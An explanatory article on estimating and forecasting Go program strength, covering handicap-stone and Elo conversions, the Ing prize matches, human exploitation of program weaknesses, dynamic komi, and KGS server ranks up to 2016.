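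| Level | Lead needed for a 75% chance | Elo points per grade |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu to 6 kyu | 4 grades | 48 |
| 5 kyu to 3 kyu | 3 grades | 64 |
| 2 kyu to 3 dan | 2 grades | 95 |
| 4 dan to 6 dan | 1 grade | 191 |

Some of this rise is probably an artefact of how European tournaments pair players. Under the usual system, players with higher grades start with more points, and players meet opponents on similar totals. A 2 kyu who meets a 1 dan has usually been winning while the 1 dan has been losing, so the 2 kyu is likely to be strong for that grade and the 1 dan weak. This pulls the results towards 50%. Herman Hiddema, a Dutch 4 dan who pointed this out to Ootakamoku, added that the problem mostly disappears above 3 dan, because players there start level whatever their grade. The true value of a stone at kyu level is therefore higher than the table shows, and rises less steeply towards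 the top.

### Why a stone gains value

A handicap stone gives a nearly fixed lead in points, as antti's KataGo estimates showed, but stronger players are less likely to lose that lead. Almost every human move gives up some points compared with the best move available. Strong players give up fewer points per move, and their errors vary less, so the lead changes hands less often.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the final margin between two equal players varies around zero, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s points. A player with a 13-point start then wins with probability

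P = Φ(13 / s).

A 13-point lead can be a modest advantage or a nearly decisive one, depending on s. If s is 36 points, the player with the lead wins 64% of the time, which is the European formula's figure for one grade near 1 dan. If s is 12 points, as in Ootakamoku's professional games, the chance is 86%. In a game of 250 moves with independent errors, s is the typical variation in the loss per move multiplied by √250 (about 16), so these values of s correspond to variations of 2.3 and 0.8 points per move. The per-move figures are only approximate because real errors are not independent, since a player who is behind takes more risks.

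Thinking time should have a similar effect, because players make fewer mistakes when they have longer to think. One European player observed, without giving figures, that outsiders beat the favourites less often in top tournaments with long time limits. The lead itself may also be larger between strong players. Cauwet and colleagues note that fair komi rises with the players' strength, presumably because weak players don't get the full value from moving first.

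Cauwet and colleagues also found a problem with adding up Elo differences over long distances. They played programs with different amounts of search against each other at several small board games, including NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal. They then measured the distance from the weakest program to the strongest both by adding up the gaps between programs adjacent in strength and from the results of the strongest against the weakest. The two measurements differed, although the Elo formula implies they should be equal. They concluded that the formula describes large differences in strength poorly, and suggested models in which even a very weak player keeps some minimum chance of winning.

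Their experiments did not include full-size Go games between people, so they don't show how large the error would be on the human scale. They still give a reason to build a long Elo distance from many small steps, and not to treat the total as giving a precise chance of winning one game.

### A worked example: from amateur 6 dan to 9p

Suppose a program has reached amateur 6 dan, and a forecaster wants to know how far it is from 9p. The next grade is 7 dan, which the British and European scales treat as equal to 1p. 9p is eight grades above that, so the distance is nine grades.

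The distance from amateur 6 dan to professional 9 dan (9p) is much shorter in stones. computer-go.info puts 9p at amateur 9 dan, three stones above 6 dan. The European scale rates 6 dan at 2600 and 9p at 2940, a difference of 340 points, or 3.4 stones.

For Elo points, the European formula gives the 9p odds of

((3300 − 2600) / (3300 − 2940))⁷ = (700/360)⁷ = 105 to 1,

which is a 99% chance of winning and a gap of 809 Elo points. If 9p is instead at 9 dan, or 2900, the odds are (700/400)⁷, or 50 to 1, and the gap is 680 points. Ootakamoku's rates for three stones give 610 points from the KGS games and 766 from the professional games. A forecaster who assumed that a stone is always worth 97 points, as the European formula has it near 1 dan, would get only 291.

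| Unit | Method | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | Each counted as one | 9 |
| Stones | computer-go.info | 3 |
| Stones | European Go Federation | 3.4 |
| Elo points | 97 a stone throughout | 291 |
| Elo points | Ootakamoku, KGS games | 610 |
| Elo points | European formula, 9p at 9 dan | 680 |
| Elo points | Ootakamoku, professional games | 766 |
| Elo points | European formula, 9p at 9.4 dan | 809 |

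If the gap is 291 points, the 6 dan should win about one game in six against the 9p. By the other four estimates, it should win between one and three games in a hundred.

If the program had been gaining one stone a year near 1 dan, it would be nine years from 9p counting by grades and about three years away counting by stones. But if its real rate was a steady 97 Elo points a year, it would need seven or eight years by the European formula. The grade count comes close to this only because two errors offset each other. It triples the number of stones but doesn't account for each stone being worth more Elo at higher ranks.

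These figures all stop at a typical 9p, but the best player is well above that. Kyo Kagen's 83% chance against the average 9p, combined with the January 2015 ratings, implies that Iyama would have beaten the average Japanese 9p about 95% of the time. That is a gap of nearly two stones at Ootakamoku's professional rate, while the old handicaps put 2.5 stones between 1p and 9p. Much of the average 9p's weakness comes from retired or ageing players, whom no organiser would choose to represent humanity against a program. Even so, a target of "9p" is uncertain by a stone or more.

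### The limit set by perfect play

Go is a finite game, so every position has a best possible result for each side, and a perfect player would never give up a point. A professional loses a limited number of points over a game, so some handicap would make the game even against a perfect player. If that handicap is three stones for the best professionals, no program will ever give them four, however much it improves. In the discussion *3 stones handicap against AI* (Sorin, 2019), a participant used this argument to defend a view attributed to Shin Jin-seo, that top professionals would never need four stones against a program.

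The scale in stones therefore has an end, although Elo ratings may rise without limit. As errors become rarer, each remaining fraction of a stone affects the winning chance more. In the European formula, for example, the step from 9 to 10 dan is worth 350 Elo points, the step to 11 dan is worth 493, and the step to 12 dan is worth 843, while the last step, to 13 dan, is infinite.

gennan (2020) writes in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* that the commission that prepared the formula did not discuss an upper limit. The formula implies a limit that would be 21p on the professional scale, and gennan assumes that this roughly corresponds to perfect play. On that assumption, a perfect player could give three or four stones to a world champion (about 10 dan) and five or six to a top European player (about 8 dan). The limit is weak evidence about perfect play because it is a by-product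 of a curve meant for ordinary tournament players, who are far below it.

It does match what professionals have traditionally guessed. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005) starts from a passage in Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO*, which reports that most estimates put God three ranks above the top professionals. One professional reportedly would not bet his life on a game against God without a four-stone handicap.

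BobMyers tried to calculate how many stones separate professionals from God, a perfect player. Professional commentators often find a move that would have won the game for the loser. If they can do so in half of all lost games, a player with this analysis would win 75% of games instead of 50%, which BobMyers counts as a 1.5-stone advantage. If God's advantage over professionals is three times as large, the gap is 4.5 stones. Dave Sigaty objected that commentators usually find improvements, not clear wins, and that the opponent could have improved earlier too. The factor of three is also a guess, so the calculation adds little to the traditional estimates.

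A more basic objection to treating the limit as fixed is that a perfect player who is behind has no particular reason to choose the moves that people find most confusing. A program trained on human mistakes could overplay where it expects people to respond badly, and might win at handicaps where a perfect player would lose. One participant in Sorin's discussion suggested that professionals might be "4 stones from God and 6 stones from the Devil". Another doubted that trickery could be worth two stones at professional level, but thought three stones was too low an estimate of the distance to perfect play, because programs were already two stones ahead of professionals in 2019 and still improving.

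A forecast that ends at the best human player depends less on the exact limit than on how far the limit is above that player. With the champion at 10 dan and the limit at 13 dan, programs can pass every human before reaching the limit, but their progress in stones may already be slowing by then. A straight line of one stone a year cannot continue for a decade beyond the champion, because it would reach the limit in three years.

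### A procedure for forecasts

1. Keep the record of handicap games in stones. For each game, note the opponent's name, grade and rating on the date of play, so that the conversion can change later.

2. Define the target as a player, such as the top-rated professional in the world, and not as "9p". Compare programs with that player directly where possible. If a program needs four stones for an even game with the champion, it is 3½ stones behind under any mapping.

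3. State how professional grades convert to amateur ones. Suppose the same program needs four stones against a 1p. Wedd's mapping puts it at 2.8 dan, 6.2 stones below a 9p. The European mapping puts it at 3.5 dan, 5.9 stones below, and the British one also gives 3.5 dan but leaves only 5.5 stones to go. Also name the system behind any amateur grade, because gennan estimates that a Japanese 8 dan could be anywhere from 5 to 7 dan in Europe.

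4. Treat a program at a system's highest rank as having at least that strength. Leave the flat part of its record out of the trend, or replace it with results from handicap games.

5. Run the forecast under at least two sets of assumptions that differ in the direction of their likely errors. One version could use Wedd's mapping, a target of 9 dan and steady progress in stones. Another could put the champion at 10 dan and assume steady progress in Elo points, with the value of a stone rising as in the European formula. The second will give a later date. Publish both dates, since the gap between them is uncertainty that more games between programs and weaker players won't remove.

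## Estimating a program's strength from handicap games against people

This procedure can start from Nick Wedd's list on computer-go.info, which gives the opponent, handicap and result of public games between people and leading programs from 1986 to 2017. A single game gives only a rough bound on a program's strength. If the program wins, it is probably not much weaker than the level at which the handicap would make the game even. If it loses, it is probably not much stronger than that level.

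### Turning results into bounds

Wedd used part of the list for the graph of program strength on computer-go.info. A game counts if it was a public game between a leading program and a person of known rank, played on a full-size board with a handicap under 18 stones. Wedd corrects Korean ranks but makes no other correction for differences between ranking systems.

The calculation is easiest with the grades on a number line, where 2 dan is 2, 1 dan is 1, 1 kyu is 0 and 2 kyu is −1. If the person gives n stones, the program has a 50% chance when its strength is at the even point:

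even point = person's grade − (n − ½).

Handtalk played an eleven-stone match against 6 dans in November 1997. The even point is 6 − 10.5 = −4.5, midway between 5 kyu and 6 kyu. Wedd rounds this to 6 kyu and allows a margin of one stone on each side. Each of Handtalk's two wins adds a dark band to the graph, covering every strength below 7 kyu, and its one loss adds a light band covering every strength above 5 kyu. The bands are partly transparent, so the shading builds up where several results agree.

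Wedd calls a strength inside a single band only "slightly improbable", and the rating formulas support that caution. A program one grade below the even point would still win 30% of its games under the KGS constant for kyu players, 40% under the European formula at this level, and 17% under the AGA rule.

Even three games give only a rough estimate of strength. Handtalk would have won two or more of the three only 5% of the time if its chance in each game had been 13.5%, and would have lost at least one only 5% of the time if its chance had been 98.3%. By the KGS constant, these chances correspond to strengths 2.2 grades below the even point and 4.8 grades above it. The match is therefore consistent with a strength anywhere from about 8 kyu to 1 kyu, with 5 kyu most likely.

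Later losses lower the top of the estimated range. In each of the next three years, the leading program lost all three games at nine stones, a handicap at which a program between 3 and 4 kyu would win half the time. Using the same constant, a program stronger than about 3 kyu would lose all three games less than 5% of the time. If the three programs were equally strong, their nine losses together lower this limit to between 4 and 5 kyu.

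### The Ing prize matches

Most of the evidence from before 2000 comes from one series of matches. The Ing Foundation of Taiwan ran an annual tournament for Go programs from 1985 to 2000, and the winner then played young Taiwanese experts for extra prizes. Wedd describes the usual opponents as inseis, or trainee professionals, in their early teens and about amateur 6 dan. According to Smart Games, the site of David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, they were youth champions aged about 12, typically 5 or 6 dan.

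The prizes were larger for smaller handicaps, from 100,000 Taiwanese dollars for winning two games out of three at 17 stones to 400,000 at nine stones and 10 million at two. The top prize, for winning a best-of-seven match without handicap, was 40 million, or more than a million US dollars. Once a program had won a prize, later challengers had to attempt the next one.

The table gives Wedd's results and the even point for each match. An asterisk marks matches where Wedd lists no rank for the opponents, and the even point for these is based on an assumed rank of 6 dan.

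| Year | Program | Opponents | Stones | Program's wins | Even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Goliath | one 6 dan, aged 16 | 17 | 0 of 1 | 11–12 kyu |
| 1991 | Goliath | three 5 dans | 17 | 3 of 3 | 12–13 kyu |
| 1991 | Goliath | three 5 dans | 15 | 0 of 3 | 10–11 kyu |
| 1993 | Handtalk | three 3 dans, aged 12 | 15 | 1 of 3 | 12–13 kyu |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | three top youth players | 15 | 0 of 3 | 9–10 kyu* |
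| 1995 | Handtalk | youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 15 | 2 of 3 | 9–10 kyu* |
| 1995 | Handtalk | youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 13 | 2 of 3 | 7–8 kyu* |
| 1996 | Handtalk | three young players | 11 | 0 of 3 | 5–6 kyu* |
| 1997 | Handtalk | three inseis | 11 | 2 of 3 | 5–6 kyu |
| 1998 | Many Faces of Go | three inseis | 9 | 0 of 3 | 3–4 kyu |
| 1999 | Go4++ | three inseis | 9 | 0 of 3 | 3–4 kyu |
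| 2000 | Wulu | three inseis | 9 | 0 of 3 | 3–4 kyu |

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, plotted these attempts by year and handicap and measured progress by the boundary between wins and losses. Programs improved by a bit under one stone a year, but unevenly. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and at another time stayed the same for three years. Grace notes that the prizes could show progress only in two-stone steps.

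These steps would make even steady progress look uneven. Suppose that programs needed 17 stones in 1991 and improved by 0.8 stones a year. They would need 14.6 stones in 1994, 13 in 1996 and 10.6 in 1999, so the record would drop from 17 to 15 in 1994, to 13 in 1996 and to 11 in 1999. The real drops came within two years of these dates, and luck could easily account for the difference. By the KGS constant, a program that is one stone too weak for a prize still has a 22% chance of winning two games out of three.

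A lucky win also had a permanent effect on the prizes, because the handicap never went back up. A program one stone too weak would have a 52% chance of winning the prize at least once if it tried three years in a row. A forecaster who uses only the prizes won will therefore tend to date some improvements too early. The losses in Wedd's list help correct this.

The strength of the human opponents also varied. Goliath beat 5 dans at 17 stones in 1991, and Handtalk lost to 3 dans at 15 stones in 1993. The second test looks two stones harder on the prize scale, but both handicaps would give an even game to a program of the same rank. Handtalk's opponents in 1995 were 9 or 10 years old. If they were also 3 dan, its win at 13 stones was at a handicap that would be even for a program between 10 and 11 kyu, the same level at which Goliath had lost four years earlier. The drop from 17 stones to 13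 would then be largely due to the choice of children. Wedd counts the 1995 opponents as about 6 dan, but Fotland's report of the following year's event, on computer-go.info, stresses that the human players were "quite strong" that time, and Handtalk lost all three games.

The opponents' grades give a rate of improvement similar to Grace's. Goliath's 1991 results put it at about −10.5 on the number line, halfway between its win and its loss. In 2000 the best programs were probably between the even points for eleven stones (−4.5) and nine (−2.5). That is a gain of six to eight grades in nine years, or 0.7 to 0.9 a year.

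Handicaps are easy to misread, and a mistake of one stone is more than a year's progress at Grace's rate. The Ing Foundation counted the moves that Black made before normal alternation began. Black then played again before White's first move, so the foundation's "16 moves" were 17 stones in the usual Western count. Smart Games uses the foundation's numbers, while Wedd uses Western ones. Even the organisers of the 1998 event mixed them up. Their press page, computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* (1998), announced a challenge at ten stones, but the match took place at nine, and Wedd's report of the result on computer-go.info gives the prize for eight.

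### Opponents who know the program

The inseis had little experience of the programs they faced. In 1995 the children had a few minutes to practise, according to Fotland's account on computer-go.info. People who knew how programs played could give them far larger handicaps.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Stones | Program's result | Even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | Handtalk | Janice Kim, 1p | 25 | Lost | 19 kyu |
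| November 1997 | Handtalk | three inseis, 6 dan | 11 | Won 2 of 3 | 5–6 kyu |
| February 1998 or earlier | Go++ | Jean-loup Gailly, 5 kyu | 20 | Lost | 24–25 kyu |
| July 1998 or earlier | Handtalk | Jean-loup Gailly, 5 kyu | 17 | Lost | 21–22 kyu |
| August 1998 | Many Faces of Go | Martin Müller, 5 dan | 29 | Lost | 24–25 kyu |

Gailly had played Handtalk many times to find its weaknesses. Müller's *Computer Go Game Records* includes wins by Gailly at handicaps of 12, 13 and 14 stones, the last by 117 points. Programs of that period often repeated the same mistake in the same position, so an opponent who discovered a blunder in one game could set it up again in the next. Wedd estimates that a persistent opponent could improve by nine stones or more this way. Gailly used the commercial version of Handtalk, which may have been weaker than the one that played for the Ing prize, but Wedd thinks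 Gailly's practice against the program mattered more.

Müller's game is different because he had not practised against Many Faces at huge handicaps. But he had written a rival program, Explorer, and knew how programs tended to fail. In *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (2001), Müller describes how he first scattered stones around the board to look for weak points, then worked on Black's groups one at a time. A group is safe from capture if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes. By move 85 he had reduced a large corner group to one eye, and Many Faces wasted many moves trying to save it. Later he cut off a second group and killed it using a hidden connection between two eyes that had looked independent. He won by six points, three months before the same program won the Ing tournament.

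Luck cannot explain the difference between these results and those of the Ing matches. Handtalk's even point against Gailly was 16 grades below the one against the inseis. If the KGS constant held across a gap that large, Gailly's chance of winning at 17 stones against a program of 5 to 6 kyu would be about one in 800,000. The formula fails because it assumes that each player has a single strength and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two players' strengths, while Handtalk's results also depended on how well the opponent knew it.

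A human opponent can learn to play better against a program within a single afternoon. In 2000, Go4++ played Liao Xingwen, a six-year-old of about 4 dan. The British Go Association's *Computer / Human Go Challenge* recounts that Liao at first suspected some of the program's strange moves were tricks. Liao grew more confident as it became clear that they were simply bad, won the even game by 54½ points, and then won again after giving the program nine stones. The association suggested a rank of 8 kyu for Go4++, but warned that programs are hard to rate because people improve so quickly against them.

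Wedd's limit of 18 stones excludes the games at 20, 25 and 29 stones from the graph and keeps every Ing match. But it also keeps Gailly's 17-stone win over Handtalk, which distorts the estimate for the same reason as the excluded games. A better method would be to record how many times each opponent had played the program before, and to estimate its strength against newcomers and experienced opponents separately. The results against newcomers are the better guide for forecasting a short match against a champion who has never seen the program, while those against experienced opponents matter more if the program is on public sale with a prize for anyone who beats it.

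Wedd considered the problem less serious from 2008, when all the leading programs used Monte Carlo methods. These programs choose moves by simulating many partly random games from the current position, so an opponent can't be sure that a program will repeat its blunder. Müller later wrote on a computer Go mailing list that this kind of search also removes some of the old weaknesses automatically. This is probably because many of the simulated games end with the capture of a group that is in danger, even when no rule in the program recognises the danger.

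Exploiting these programs had become harder, but people still learned from playing them, so the order of the games affected the result. In February 2009 several professionals and strong amateurs played MoGo, a Monte Carlo program, at an event in Taiwan. Wedd noticed that whenever a person and MoGo each won at least one game, the person had lost the first and won all the rest. Wedd attributed this to experience from the first game or advice from the other players.

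### Nerves, uncertain ranks and selection

A win by the program is less informative if the person played below their usual level. In 2005 a 13-year-old of about 6 dan gave Many Faces 15 stones on stage in Japan, while a professional commented on the game. According to Fotland, the boy was nervous, played to avoid blunders, gave up many points in the endgame and lost. In 1997 Janice Kim lost to Many Faces on a small board while playing several other opponents at once. Wedd's rules exclude Kim's game because of the board size but allow the 2005 game.

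Many Faces' win at 15 stones in 2005 shows only that the program was probably no weaker than 10 or 11 kyu, which earlier results had already made likely. A forecaster who plotted each year's match handicap as the program's strength would also see a false decline from 1997, when Handtalk won at 11 stones.

Ranks cause larger errors, especially with children, who improve quickly and may hold several grades at once. In 1998 the organisers of the Ing event advertised that Handtalk had beaten a 10-year-old 3 dan, Saori Ishihara, without a handicap. If her rank were accurate, the program was probably at least 2 dan, about five grades above the upper limit implied by its successors' losses at nine stones. Chen Zhixing, who wrote Handtalk, corrected the claim, saying that a club had awarded the 3 dan, that the Japanese professional association rated Ishihara 1 dan, and that the program was Goemate,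 a rewritten version of Handtalk. Even with the lower rating, the win implies a strength of at least 1 kyu. Chen also said that she was weak at reading whether groups live or die, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

Strong programs did not always play the deciding matches. Chen reported that Goemate won only a third of more than 50 games against the older Handtalk, so the leading team's program may have become weaker between the 1997 and 1998 tournaments. In 2000 Wulu won the tournament, although Goemate had beaten it by 110 points. Goemate lost its last game after a communication fault interrupted play and its opponent revived a group that had seemed dead. In computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*, one participant still thought Goemate was the strongest program. The same page describes Wulu's opponents as "local dan-level youngsters", while Wedd lists them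 as Taiwanese inseis. If they were 3 dan, the even point falls from between 3 and 4 kyu to between 6 and 7 kyu.

Some results depend on accidents. Around move 100 of the first 1995 games, when Handtalk seemed to be doing well, a reporter stepped on a power cord and shut down all the computers. The players started over, and Handtalk won two of the three new games. In 1988, Codan's author resigned a 17-stone game that the program may have been winning. According to Müller, the author had apparently forgotten that Ing scoring gave Black 17 extra points for the handicap.

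Wedd can list only games that became known, so the list favours surprising results. Müller's 29-stone game, for example, began as an informal experiment at a Go congress, and the players agreed that he could have three tries. He won the first, but a win on the third would have attracted nearly as much attention, and few people would have written about three defeats.

Grace recommends giving more weight to competitions planned in advance than to examples chosen afterwards. The Ing matches do well by this standard because the organisers fixed the handicap before play, a tournament selected the program, and Wedd recorded defeats as well as wins. But the matches depended on a sponsor, and after they ended, Wedd's list has only three full-board games until March 2008. In all three the program received at least nine stones and won. A trend through those years therefore depends mostly on the games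 at either end. From 2008 professionals played many exhibition matches against programs, but Diamond (2016), in *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, was unsure how seriously the professionals took them.

### When the program maximises the wrong thing

Handicap games can also underrate a program because of how it chooses moves. A person who receives nine stones can play safely, giving up a few points each time to keep most of the lead. Many Faces did not do this in the 29-stone game. Müller thought its main problem was fighting a stronger opponent on equal terms, when slow, very safe moves would have protected more of its advantage.

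Monte Carlo programs have the opposite problem. They usually maximise the estimated chance of winning, not the size of the win. When a program is far ahead, almost every move appears to win, so a good move and a careless one look nearly the same. The same problem occurs when it is far behind, because almost every move appears to lose.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, use a formula that makes the effect easy to calculate. If a player is expected to finish α points ahead and receives x bonus points, the chance of winning is

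P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x))),

where β is higher when the expected score is more certain. Take β = 0.1 as an example. In an even position, a mistake that costs ten points lowers the chance from 50% to 27%. With a lead of 100 points, the same mistake lowers it from 99.995% to 99.988%. If the program estimates such chances from 10,000 simulated games per move, random variation of about 0.01 percentage points hides the difference.

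The program can make many such mistakes before they affect its estimate. These mistakes would be harmless if the estimate were right, since winning by one point is enough, but the simulated opponent plays much worse than a professional. By the time the estimate starts to fall, the person may have recovered most of the handicap.

In the forum discussion *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (2016), someone who had played about 30 games against programs reported that the programs gave up points easily when ahead. When Crazy Stone was only a few points behind, it sometimes began to play absurd moves and lost by more than 100. The margin of a win is therefore a poor measure of such a program's strength. Toby Manning, who refereed AlphaGo's first match against a professional in 2015, lost a trial game to it by about 17 points. Writing in the same insert as Diamond, he recalled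 doubting that AlphaGo was of professional strength, but added that it might have been playing conservatively because it was ahead. AlphaGo went on to win the match 5–0.

One remedy is to change the komi the program uses in its search. Suppose the program is Black, has nine stones and leads by about 100 points. If the simulations give White 100 extra points, Black wins about half of them, and a ten-point mistake noticeably lowers its win rate again. The program reduces this imaginary komi as the game goes on, so by the end it is playing for the real result. When the person plays Black, the program gives itself the extra points and looks for moves that narrow the gap.

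In *handicap 29 prize*, Althoefer credited the technique known as dynamic komi with enabling Monte Carlo programs to handle handicaps. He offered 1,000 euros to the programmer of the first such program to repeat Müller's feat by giving the 1998 version of Many Faces 29 stones and winning three games out of five. Nobody had claimed the prize when the offer ended in 2020, but there is no record of how many programmers tried, so some program may have been capable of winning it.

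Morandin and colleagues' program, SAI, deals with the problem in its neural network, which estimates α and β, and so the chance of winning at any komi, whereas AlphaGo's network estimates a single chance. To train SAI, they sometimes took a position from the middle of a practice game, changed the komi to make the position even, and had the program play on. When choosing a move, SAI can average the winning chance over a range of imaginary bonus points, from none to the number that would make the game even. At the most extreme setting, it treats every position as even and so competes for every point.

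With this objective, SAI won fewer games against opponents of similar strength because it took risks to gain points it didn't need. The drop was much smaller when SAI used the objective only while its estimated chance of winning was above 70%. In games between equal versions, this raised its average margin of victory with White from 8.9 points to about 17. Against a version whose strength the researchers placed between strong amateurs and professionals, SAI's best versions won 97% of games at normal komi and 64% when giving up six points. All these games were on a 9-by-9 board, where two stones are a prohibitive handicap, so they don't show how well the method would work with nine stones on a full board.

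A test on the full board suggests that adjusting the komi may not be enough. In *Handicap go with LZ variable komi* (2019), a forum user had a modified version of Leela Zero, an open-source program based on the published design of AlphaGo's successor, give nine stones to GNU Go, an older program listed as 5 kyu. Leela Zero won seven of the ten games. Adding eight and a half grades for the handicap and one for winning more than half the games puts Leela Zero between 5 and 6 dan. Programs of this type were already beating top professionals in even games, so this estimate is several grades too low, although ten games against another program are weak evidence.

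These distortions can also affect the trend. A program that needs nine stones plays much of the game with a large lead, and one that needs four does so less often. As programs improve and their handicaps shrink, careless play hurts their results less, so their progress in stones looks faster than it would in even games. Adding dynamic komi to a program could likewise improve its results at large handicaps by a stone or more without changing its even games. A forecaster can check for this by comparing the program's handicap results with even games against people near its estimated grade.

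## Using server ranks and program-only ratings, and allowing for hardware

Exhibition matches are rare, so a forecaster who relies on them may have only a handful of games a year. From 2005, programs played rated games on the KGS server against anyone who wanted a game, and received ranks on the same scale as people. These ranks were better evidence because the games didn't need a sponsor and defeats counted as much as surprising wins.

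The number of games matters most. Under the KGS formula, if games are nearly even, chance alone gives a rank a standard error (the typical size of a random error) of about

2 / (k√n) grades

after n games. With the constant for dan players, k = 1.3, that is 0.9 grades for a three-game match and 0.2 grades for 58 games. Some programs played thousands of games, which makes this error negligible, but KGS ranks also have several systematic errors.

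### How KGS fixes its scale

According to KGS's *Rating System*, the server continuously recalculates each rank from the ranked games of the last 180 days. Only full-board games with a handicap of six stones or fewer count, so results like Gailly's win at 17 stones can't affect a program's rank. Professionals on the server keep the grade their association gave them.

The formula determines only the differences between players, so KGS fixes the scale with anchors, who are regular players with stable ranks. According to KGS's *Anchors*, KGS assigns each anchor a fixed rank, calculates everyone's rank from their games, and then shifts all the ranks by the same amount so that the anchors' average matches the average of their assigned ranks. An anchor who stops playing or starts improving loses the role. KGS used to publish the list of anchors, but anchors who knew their role began to play fewer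 rated games, and only on their best days, so KGS now keeps the list secret.

A change of anchors can move most ranks up or down slightly at the same time. Before treating a small jump in a program's rank as progress, a forecaster should check whether other players' ranks jumped on the same day.

### Fast games

yoyoma (2010) reported in *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* that in August 2010 the account Zen19 became the first program to hold a 3 dan rank on KGS for at least 20 games. The account ran Zen, a Japanese Monte Carlo program. Another account, Zen19N, ran the same program in slower games, with 30 minutes for each player and then 30 seconds a move. Its rank was on the border between 1 kyu and 1 dan, about two and a half grades lower than Zen19's.

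Short time limits hurt people more than programs. Mike Novack, a participant in the discussion, pointed to two accounts that ran Many Faces of Go on the same hardware, one with 30 minutes for all its moves and the other with ten seconds for each. Both limits allow a similar amount of time per move on average, but the program did better against people at ten seconds a move. Novack attributed this to the fixed limit per move, which stops people from saving time on easy moves to use on hard ones, as they normally would.

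Some players did not believe the ranks from fast games. One had watched Many Faces, then 1 dan, and thought most of its moves were worse than a 5 kyu's. Another found 1 kyu or 1 dan much more plausible for Zen than 3 dan. Novack replied that a program that wins half its games against 1 dans must be 1 dan, however bad its moves look. That is correct at the time limit used in those games. Important matches between people usually allow much more time, so the slow account's rank is a better guide to how a program would do in such a match.

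The gap between fast and slow ranks changed, so a forecaster should plot fast and slow accounts as separate series instead of subtracting a fixed amount from every fast rank. In June 2011, yoyoma put the gap at about one stone in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, and the description of Zen's strongest account gave the same figure, estimating 5 dan for fast games and 4 dan for longer ones. In March 2012, the fast account was 6 dan and Zen19N was 5 dan.

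### Several accounts for one program

Zen's accounts also ran on different computers. Zen19D, which reached 5 dan in 2011, used six networked PCs with a total of 26 processor cores. A chart of the highest-ranked account at each date mixes improvements in the program with changes in hardware and time limit.

Taking the highest rank also favours lucky streaks. Crazy Stone, playing under the name bonobot, reached 5 dan just before Zen19D did, but was back at 4 dan within days. Sensei's Library, a collaborative Go website, tries to exclude such cases from its list of program ranks by requiring a program to hold a rank for 20 rated games in a row. A program that plays all day can do this in a few hours, while a person might take weeks. A monthly average would be a safer measure.

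### How quickly a rank responds

KGS players often complain that a rank gets stuck after many games. In *A Curious Case Study in KGS Ranks*, Mef tests this with an extreme case, an account called GnuGo2 that ran GNU Go. It had played about 17,000 rated games in six months, or 94 a day, and was a very stable 11 kyu. A set-up mistake then made it forfeit almost every game for one day. It won 6 games and lost 236, and its rank fell by about a fifth of a stone.

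One reader thought such a small fall after 236 losses proved that ranks were stuck. Mef answered that the bad day was only about 1.5% of the games in the period. We can use the KGS formula to judge between them. At its usual win rate of about 41%, GnuGo2 would have won about 95 more games that day. With the formula's constant for kyu players, a difference of one stone corresponds to about 3,500 wins over 17,000 games. If all games counted equally, the rank would have fallen by 95/3,500, or 0.03 stones. The actual fall was about seven times as large because KGS gives older games less weight.

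A rank therefore seems to reflect mostly the last month or two of play. For a program that gains one grade a year, a one-month delay understates its strength by less than a tenth of a grade, which a forecaster can ignore. The delay matters more when a new version is much stronger, because the old version's losses keep the rank too low for some weeks. Starting a new account avoids this.

### Few opponents near the top

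Ranks become less reliable as a program approaches the strength of the best players on the server. On 28 January 2016 an account called Zen19X became the first program to reach 7 dan on KGS, according to yoyoma (2012), in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, a discussion still active in 2016. Uberdude pointed out that nearly all of the account's games were against low-dan players with moderate handicaps. It had played only one even game against a 7 dan, which it won. There were few 7 dans on the server, and the many weaker players accepted its game offers more quickly.

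This makes the rank depend on the uncertain value of a handicap stone. Games against players of similar strength avoid this problem. Within three days Zen19X had beaten two 6 dans, two 7 dans and two 8 dans. One of the 8 dans was the European professional Pavol Lisý, although he gave up komi in that game. Uberdude then found the 7 dan rank more believable.

A single exhibition game a week later gave much weaker evidence. Atsushi Ida, a Japanese 8p, gave Zen four stones and lost. On Wedd's mapping an 8p is 8⅔ dan, so a program of about 5 dan would have had an even chance of winning. Zen's win was consistent with 7 dan but hardly supported it.

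Strong opponents on a server may also not try very hard. Later in 2016 another account reached 8 dan, after Zen's programmer added a neural network that estimates who is winning. In the discussion *Zen19K 8d*, yoyoma described a game in which Zen gave two stones to a strong player, who began with two nearly worthless moves in the corners and lost. Another participant guessed that this version would rank about 400th among professionals at 15 seconds a move, 600th with 30 minutes each and 800th with two hours each. If this rough guess is right, fast games still overstated how well the program would do against professionals in slower games.

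### The record from 2005 to 2016

Grace collected the ranks of programs that entered KGS's computer tournaments from 2005 to 2013. Each rank was based on all the program's rated games on the server, and the tournaments only determined the dates on which it was recorded. For Zen19, Grace averaged each month's ranks and checked them against archived parts of its rating history. Zen19 gained close to one dan a year from 2009.

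Grace also plotted the list from Sensei's Library and found an improvement of about one stone a year. Both sets of figures come from KGS, so this checks Grace's arithmetic more than it adds separate evidence. The data are also weak because many programs had no rank when they entered a tournament, and their hardware varied. Grace's chart for 2009 to 2013 leaves out programs that never reached a dan grade, so it describes only the better programs.

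yoyoma's posts, and replies to them, give dates for Zen's main accounts.

| Date | Account | Games | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Zen19 | Fast | 3 dan |
| August 2010 | Zen19N | Slow | 1 kyu to 1 dan |
| June 2011 | Zen19D | Fast | 5 dan |
| January 2012 | Zen19S | Slow | 5 dan |
| March 2012 | Zen19D | Fast | 6 dan |
| March 2012 | Zen19N | Slow | 5 dan |
| January 2016 | Zen19X | Not stated | 7 dan |

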